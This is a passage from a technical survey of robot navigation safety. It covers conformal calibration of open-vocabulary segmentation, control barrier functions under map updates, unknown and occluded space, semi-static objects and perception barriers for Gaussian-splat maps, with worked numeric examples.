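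Like embedding distances, scoring each label independently of the others can keep a threshold valid when new words are added. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (Munim, Saiem and Adnan, 2026) converts existing open-vocabulary segmentation models to score labels this way. It uses conformal risk control, a variant of conformal prediction that bounds an average loss, here the share of pixels whose true label is missing from the prediction set.

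When the label list grew from 150 to 845 names after calibration for a 10% miss rate, the miss rate rose to between 13.8% and 15.4% in models of two families, CAT-Seg and FC-CLIP. It exceeded the target in each of 500 random splits of the images. In a third model, SED, the prediction sets became much larger than necessary. Softmax is only one of the causes. CAT-Seg keeps only the 256 best-scoring labels in each part of an image, and in both CAT-Seg and SED each label's score also depends directly on the other labels through the network's attention layers.

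Set size was a poor indicator of the lost coverage. In one CAT-Seg model, the sets grew from 1.91 to 2.16 labels per pixel, but keeping the target coverage would have taken 3.47. An operator who sees the sets grow could easily think that the calibration is adapting.

Scoring each label against a fixed bank of several hundred names, whatever names the user requests, fixes the problem without retraining. A single calibration then kept the miss rate below 10% at every vocabulary size. This added at most one label per pixel for CAT-Seg and SED, and the largest CAT-Seg model took about four times as long to run. The calibration also held when a language model picked new names for each image, whereas the old thresholds missed more than 20%. CORE, the hazard filter of Ravichandran and colleagues, picks its classes for each image in this way, so calibrating its segmentation would run into the same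 problem.

This guarantee covers the original names. The guarantee for names added later is weaker, though those are often the ones that matter to a robot. Munim and colleagues prove a bound for added names that holds if the calibration names are a random sample of all the names anyone might request. With such a sample, the miss rate for added names was 9.1%, but the sets held about 29 labels per pixel. At least one of those labels will probably call for a large clearance, so the robot will tend to keep its distance from everything. When the calibration names were instead the common classes, which benchmarks usually label first, the miss rate for added names was between 17.6% and 22.3%.

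A bound on the share of missed pixels also works poorly for small hazards. A cable that covers 1% of an image can be missing from every set while that share stays far below 10%.

### From sets to a barrier

The methods of Dixit, Sundarsingh, Wang and their colleagues produce sets for route planners. A safety filter can also use these sets with the distance-field method of Zhang and colleagues, inflating each occupied cell by the largest clearance required by any label in its set, plus any calibrated margin for position errors. If every set contains the true label and every margin covers the position error, the perceived safe set lies inside the true one. The failure rates add up, so with a 10% level for positions and another 10% for labels, the chance that this inclusion fails is at most 20%.

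The inclusion condition has to hold throughout a run, so a score for a single moment requires splitting the accepted error α over all moments, while a score that covers a whole environment needs no correction. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a controller for a robot that balances on a ball, predicts where obstacles will be at each of N future steps and calibrates a radius for each step. Covering the whole prediction requires an error level of α/N per step. For 20 steps and 10% overall, that is 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 recorded trajectories. Kim and Kim calibrate at 10% per cell, which does not bound the error over a whole flight, so they would need the same kind of correction. A one-minute flight with ten checks a second has 600 checks, and dividing 10% by 600 requires at least 5,999 calibration scores.

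A barrier also has to allow for momentum, which a planner that checks only positions can ignore. Kim and Kim apply the stopping-distance barrier from the first section to each forbidden cell and add a margin m:

h = d − m − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the cell, v²/(2a) is the stopping distance, and m covers how far the vehicle strays from its planned path. The planner and the command filter both use this condition, so the planner doesn't add a second buffer that would close a passage the keepout leaves open. In simulated flights through a foggy tunnel, the quadrotor entered the keepout in far fewer flights than with the usual arrangement.

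A grid of inflated cells gives h the kinks described earlier. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) instead gets a smooth function by fitting an ellipsoid to each obstacle's point cloud. The score is the factor by which the ellipsoid has to grow to contain the obstacle's true points. After calibration, h measures how much further the enlarged ellipsoid could grow before touching the robot. The quadratic program is the usual one, plus a constraint that keeps the set of permitted commands from becoming empty.

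Multiplying an obstacle's size is questionable because position errors don't grow in proportion to it. A 3 cm error on a pole with a 5 cm radius requires a factor of 1.6. If there are enough poles in the calibration set to determine the threshold, the same factor extends a table's 1 m semi-axis by 60 cm. The guarantee also applies to one obstacle at a time, so with five obstacles and a 10% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one extends outside its enlarged shape can be as high as 50%. Dong and colleagues tested the method only in numerical simulations.

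A filter also has fewer options than a planner when the prediction sets are large. The planner of Sundarsingh and colleagues can re-examine an uncertain cell, while a filter can only change the command it receives. If someone steers towards a cell with the set {tree, person}, the robot stops 4 m away and waits. One could lower the confidence level until a route opens, as Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest for cases where exploring doesn't help, but the ordinary guarantee assumes a level fixed before seeing the scene. Kim and Kim never lower their confidence level, but their invariance proof covers only the time between two updates of the keepout, and in smoke a wall can first appear at a later update.

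## Unseen space and maps that change while the robot moves

Kim and Kim's invariance proof, like any proof for a fixed barrier function h, holds only until the next map update. Such proofs rely on h changing continuously along the robot's path, where the filter limits how fast it can fall. When new observations arrive, the software replaces h with a different function. The filter's earlier constraints don't limit the new function's value at the robot's current position.

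### When an update moves the boundary past the robot

Suppose a velocity-controlled robot has to stay 0.5 m from obstacles, and its map contains only a wall 5 m ahead, so h is 4.5 m. The next update adds a box 0.3 m ahead that the camera had missed, and h drops to −0.2 m without passing through zero. The filter then makes the robot back away and it recovers, but a robot with momentum may not. At 1.5 m/s with a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², it needs 0.56 m to stop, so it hits the box whatever the filter does.

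Derajić states the missing requirement that the robot's state must lie in both the old and the new safe set at each update. A condition enforced under the old h cannot ensure this, so the software has to check it at the update or keep an extra margin beforehand.

Ravichandran and colleagues assume in their hazard filter, CORE, that no map update makes a safe robot's current position unsafe. They acknowledge that perception must then identify every unsafe region before the robot enters it. They also argue that one can analyse control and mapping separately, because the control loop runs almost a hundred times faster. This speed difference justifies treating the map as constant between updates, but slow mapping also makes each update more dangerous, because the robot travels farther using the old map.

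Han and colleagues replace the assumption with a condition that one can check. Their filter limits Λ, the expected number of objects in the region where an object would be too close, according to an accepted risk τ. Between updates it enforces a stricter risk level, τ − ε. If Λ rises at the update by no more than

ln(1 + ε/(1 − τ))

the robot still meets the original level τ. The expression is the difference between the two limits on Λ.

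Han and colleagues set τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, which allows Λ to rise by 0.041. In their simulation with four objects and 3,000 particles, the region may contain 7 particles before the update and 38 after it. An object that the sensor first detects inside the region can add a weight of about 1, which is 24 times the allowed rise. The condition therefore covers fluctuations in the estimates of known objects, but not objects that first appear inside the region. Han and colleagues note that, in general, no command can compensate for such an object.

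The robot must also return to the stricter level before the next update, but the controller does not enforce this. In the plotted run, h spiked at the updates and sometimes fell below zero at the stricter level, but never at the original one. Adding many false alarms made the spikes more frequent, and h occasionally became negative.

### How far ahead the robot has to see

A new obstacle does no harm if it enters the map while the robot can still stop. Suppose the sensor first registers a static obstacle at distance D, and the software needs L seconds to add it to the map. A robot moving at speed v covers vL metres in that time and then its stopping distance, v²/(2a), so

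D ≥ vL + v²/(2a)

plus whatever clearance the obstacle requires. CORE's vision-language model takes 4.1 s per image. With braking at 2 m/s², the required range is 4.1 + 0.25 = 4.35 m at 1 m/s and 2.05 + 0.06 = 2.11 m at 0.5 m/s. Almost all of this is delay. At 1 m/s, doubling the braking power would save 13 cm, while halving the delay would save 2 m.

These figures assume that the camera takes a picture just as the obstacle comes into range. If the model processes one image at a time, an obstacle that comes into range just after a picture won't appear until the next one, and the delay can reach 8.2 s. The required range is then 8.45 m at 1 m/s and 4.16 m at 0.5 m/s. CORE discards depth readings beyond 7 m, so it could not support 1 m/s even if the model made no mistakes. At its actual top speed of 0.35 m/s, it needs a range of 2.9 m. Each image in which the model misses the obstacle adds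 another 4.1 s of travel.

Derajić makes a more general assumption, called sensing adequacy, that the robot can still avoid any undetected hazard once its sensors reveal it. For a robot driving straight at an undetected wall, this rules out every state closer than the stopping distance v²/(2a), but the assumption also covers robots that can turn away. It is a requirement on the sensors and the speed, and no choice of barrier function can satisfy it.

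Occlusion makes the condition much harder to meet. A motion model can predict where a tracked object will be, but not what is behind it, so hidden geometry can appear in the map suddenly. D in the formula is therefore the distance at which a hazard comes into view, which can be far shorter than the sensor's range. If a box around a corner becomes visible only from 0.8 m away, a robot with a 4.1 s delay can take the corner at no more than 0.19 m/s. With a sensor that reports obstacles in 0.1 s, it could take the corner at 1.6 m/s.

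Even with adequate sensing, the robot can also end up outside the new safe set. A car that needs 20 m to stop but only 12 m to swerve can avoid an obstacle that appears 15 m ahead, unless the map already contains a wall on each side. The car could then avoid either the obstacle or the walls, but not both. In static scenes, basing the required sensing range on stopping distance instead of swerving distance solves this, because a car that stops on a clear path avoids every obstacle.

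### What to assume about unmapped space

An occupancy grid marks some cells as unknown, and the filter needs a rule for handling them. CORE's published formula doesn't provide one, because it uses the share of safe points in each cell, which is undefined (0/0) for a cell the robot has never observed.

Suppose the edge of the mapped space is 1 m ahead and the nominal speed is 2 m/s. The robot has a delay of 0.1 s, brakes at 2 m/s² and must stay at least 0.35 m from obstacles. An unmapped box stands just past the edge.

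| Unknown space counts as | Speed permitted at 1 m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 2 m/s | The robot needs 1.2 m to stop and hits the box |
| Occupied, with α(h) = 0.5h | 0.33 m/s | The robot stays 0.35 m away |
| Occupied only within stopping distance | 1.42 m/s | The robot stays 0.35 m away |

Treating unknown space as free gives the fastest progress and is safe only if sensing adequacy holds.

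In a static scene with an accurate map, treating unseen space as occupied also prevents map updates from putting the robot outside its safe set. An update can turn an unknown cell into a free or an occupied one, but the cell was already blocked, so the blocked area never grows. This works only if the robot stays at least as far from unknown cells as from any object that might be in them. Suppose it has to stay 1.0 m from people but only 0.35 m from the edge of the map. If it is 0.35 m from the edge and a person turns out to be standing there, h drops from 0 to −0.65 m.

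Paudel and colleagues implement this policy on a drone with two barriers, one for mapped obstacles and one for unknown space, both with a stand-off of 0.35 m. The drone touched no obstacles in its indoor flights at up to 0.2 m/s. Their software ignores small clusters of unknown cells to suppress mapping noise, so anything in those cells can still appear without warning.

They also vary the gain of the second barrier, from 0.2 per second where most nearby cells are unknown to 1 per second where the surroundings are mapped. The low gain tightens the constraint, although they describe it as relaxing the constraint so that the drone can explore. At 0.1 m outside the stand-off, the drone may move toward unknown space at up to 0.10 m/s with the high gain and 0.02 m/s with the low one. The filter is still safe, but it slows exploration where exploration would be most useful.

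A planner that treats unknown space as occupied finds no route to a goal outside the map. The third policy allows routes through unmapped space, but the robot must always be able to stop within space it has already observed. Derajić describes an earlier planner of this kind, which computes two trajectories at every step, one toward the goal and one that ends at rest in observed free space. The stopping requirement is still more restrictive than necessary, since some robots could avoid an obstacle by turning when they can no longer stop.

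None of this accounts for people who walk out of unseen space. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) assumes that hidden obstacles may be anywhere in the occluded regions and move no faster than a known limit, and builds a backup barrier function against all such motions. For example, if a robot approaching a blind corner at 1 m/s needs 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop, a hidden person walking at up to 1.5 m/s can cover 0.75 m in that time, so the robot must start braking at least 1 m from the corner. For a static box, 0.25 m would be enough. The guarantee fails if someone moves faster than the assumed limit.

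### Objects that move between visits

The robot's map of places it has already seen can also become wrong. Furniture and pallets stand still while the robot passes but may be somewhere else the next day. Roboticists call such scenes semi-static. In *Closing the Perception-Action Loop for Semantically Safe Navigation in Semi-Static Environments*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give each mapped object a consistency score, an estimate of the probability that the object has not changed. When the robot observes the object again, the software compares the new depth readings with the stored shape and updates the score by Bayes' rule. The update also accounts for whether objects of that class tend to move.

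The score then scales the barrier. With their settings, the barrier value at a distance d from an object with consistency c is

h = 3cd − 0.75 for objects likely to stay, such as walls
h = 3cd − 1.5 for objects likely to move, such as a drawer unit on wheels

and h is the smallest value over all objects, capped at 1.8. Setting h to zero gives the distance the robot's centre has to keep:

| Consistency | Likely to stay | Likely to move |
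|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.7 | 0.36 m | 0.71 m |
| 0.4 | 0.63 m | 1.25 m |

The robot's radius is 0.25 m, so its only extra clearance beside a wall with full consistency is the 0.15 m that the software adds to the thickness of every surface.

When someone pushed a drawer unit during a test, its consistency score fell, the unsafe region around it grew and the robot moved away from its planned path. Once the score dropped below 40%, the software deleted the object and rebuilt it at its new position with a high score, and the robot returned to its path. Until the object is rebuilt, the enlarged region stays centred on the old position. For an object likely to move, the region grows by at most 0.75 m, so by the triangle inequality it can cover a displacement of up to 0.75 m.

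The growth itself can cause a jump. A robot 0.9 m from the wheeled drawer unit is inside its safe set at first, but once the consistency falls below 0.56, the robot is outside the set even though it has not moved. Qian and colleagues prove nothing about this case.

One of their experiments shows how a barrier helps with smaller jumps. The robot had to pass between two drawer units while depth noise and position errors made the unsafe region expand and contract. With a planner that only required every predicted position to be safe, the robot drove up to the boundary, often ended up inside the unsafe region and got stuck. With the barrier condition, which let h shrink by at most 3% per step, it got through. It also stayed closer to the unit without wheels when the barrier included the labels. These were single demonstrations, and the robot distinguished the two units by colour.

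The consistency score changes only when the robot observes the object, so a cart that scores 0.95 in the evening still scores 0.95 the next morning if the robot hasn't seen it since. Other methods model how long objects stay in place. *Motion Belief Action* (2026) cites two of them. *Perpetua* (2025) keeps several hypotheses about each object's persistence, and a 2026 method predicts changes in a scene graph.

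Alternatively, the robot can inspect objects near its planned path that may have changed. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with a camera on the robot's hand. The robot gives priority to following the path and uses the arm's remaining freedom of movement to point the camera. In real-world tests, this gave a more consistent map and lower navigation risk than driving without such inspections.

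### Barriers that make the robot look

A safety filter can also help a robot gather information. In May 2026, Khass and colleagues added two perception barriers to their filter for Gaussian-splat maps. They score a camera view by how much it should reduce the uncertainty of the Gaussians near the planned route, and they include Gaussians from a wider area where the clearance is small.

The spatial barrier is η·d − cos φ, where η is the direction the camera points and d is the direction of travel that raises the score fastest. It is non-negative when the camera points within an angle φ of d. The angular barrier is η·d′, where d′ is the corresponding direction for turning the camera, and it makes the robot turn toward better views.

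Perception constraints can conflict with safety, because the most informative places are the poorly mapped ones, where the safety margin keeps the robot away. Khass and colleagues call this a safety–perception deadlock. Their quadratic program therefore enforces the safety constraint strictly but gives each perception constraint a slack variable, which allows violations with a penalty. In simulation, a quadratic penalty relaxed the perception constraints more gradually than a linear one and gave slightly larger safety margins.

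However, their wheeled robot is not a strong test of the deadlock. In their equations, the safety constraint limits only its forward speed and the spatial barrier limits only its turn rate, so they never restrict the same command. The slack mostly trades off looking around against following the nominal turn command.

In *Splat-CBF*, Khass and colleagues replace the two barriers with one that requires the information expected from the current view to exceed a threshold. This information depends on both position and heading, so the requirement can conflict with safety. The penalty for slack is no longer fixed and rises if the robot has recently neglected perception or if its route approaches the edge of the map.

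They compared three methods on the same simulated task:

| Method | Time to goal | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| *Splat-CBF* | 74 s | 16.6 m |
| Spatial and angular barriers | 82 s | 16.9 m |
| Safety barrier only, passive mapping | 103 s | 16.4 m |

The passive robot took the shortest path but was the slowest, because the safety filter slowed it down in poorly mapped places with little clearance. In one of the plotted runs, it stopped before reaching the goal. The robot with *Splat-CBF* met its perception constraint without slack on only 41% of the route, compared with 33% for the earlier barriers. These times come from a single task, so the 8 s difference between the two active methods could easily change on another route.

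A second experiment varied only the price of slack:

| Perception constraint | Time to goal |
|---|---|
| Adaptive price | 68 s |
| Fixed price 0.05 | 308 s |
| Fixed price 0.25 | 75 s |
| Fixed price 0.5 | 130 s |
| Fixed price 2.0 | 342 s |
| No slack allowed | Goal not reached |

With no slack allowed, the safety and perception constraints became incompatible, so the program had no solution and the robot never arrived. With the lowest penalty on slack, the robot hardly looked around and the safety filter kept intervening. With the highest, it made long detours to gather information. The robot took only 7 s longer with a well-chosen fixed penalty than with the adaptive one, so the main benefit of adapting the penalty is that it doesn't have to be tuned first.

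Because the perception constraint has to be soft, it can't guarantee that the robot looks before it moves. The stopping-distance rule can be strict, since a robot that starts at rest can always satisfy it by braking. The two would work well together. The stopping-distance rule would limit speed near unseen space, and the perception constraint would point the camera there so that the speed limit rises sooner.

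The perception barrier is also slow to compute. On a simulated robot arm reaching toward a shelf, the quadratic program took about 1 ms, but the complete filter took 0.5 to 1.5 s per update, mostly to evaluate the information score. The safety constraint is part of the same program, so a robot moving at 0.2 m/s travels up to 30 cm between safety updates unless a separate, faster filter enforces the constraint.

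The arm never collided, and adding the perception barrier increased its smallest clearance in the map with all three methods of choosing views. With the best method, the map's typical depth error fell only from 0.376 m to 0.355 m, which is still large for reaching into a shelf.

Finally, the score counts only Gaussians already in the map. Unseen space contains none, so a view into it adds nothing to the score for what might be there. The penalty on slack rises as the robot nears the edge of the map, but it still applies to a constraint about objects the robot has already mapped.
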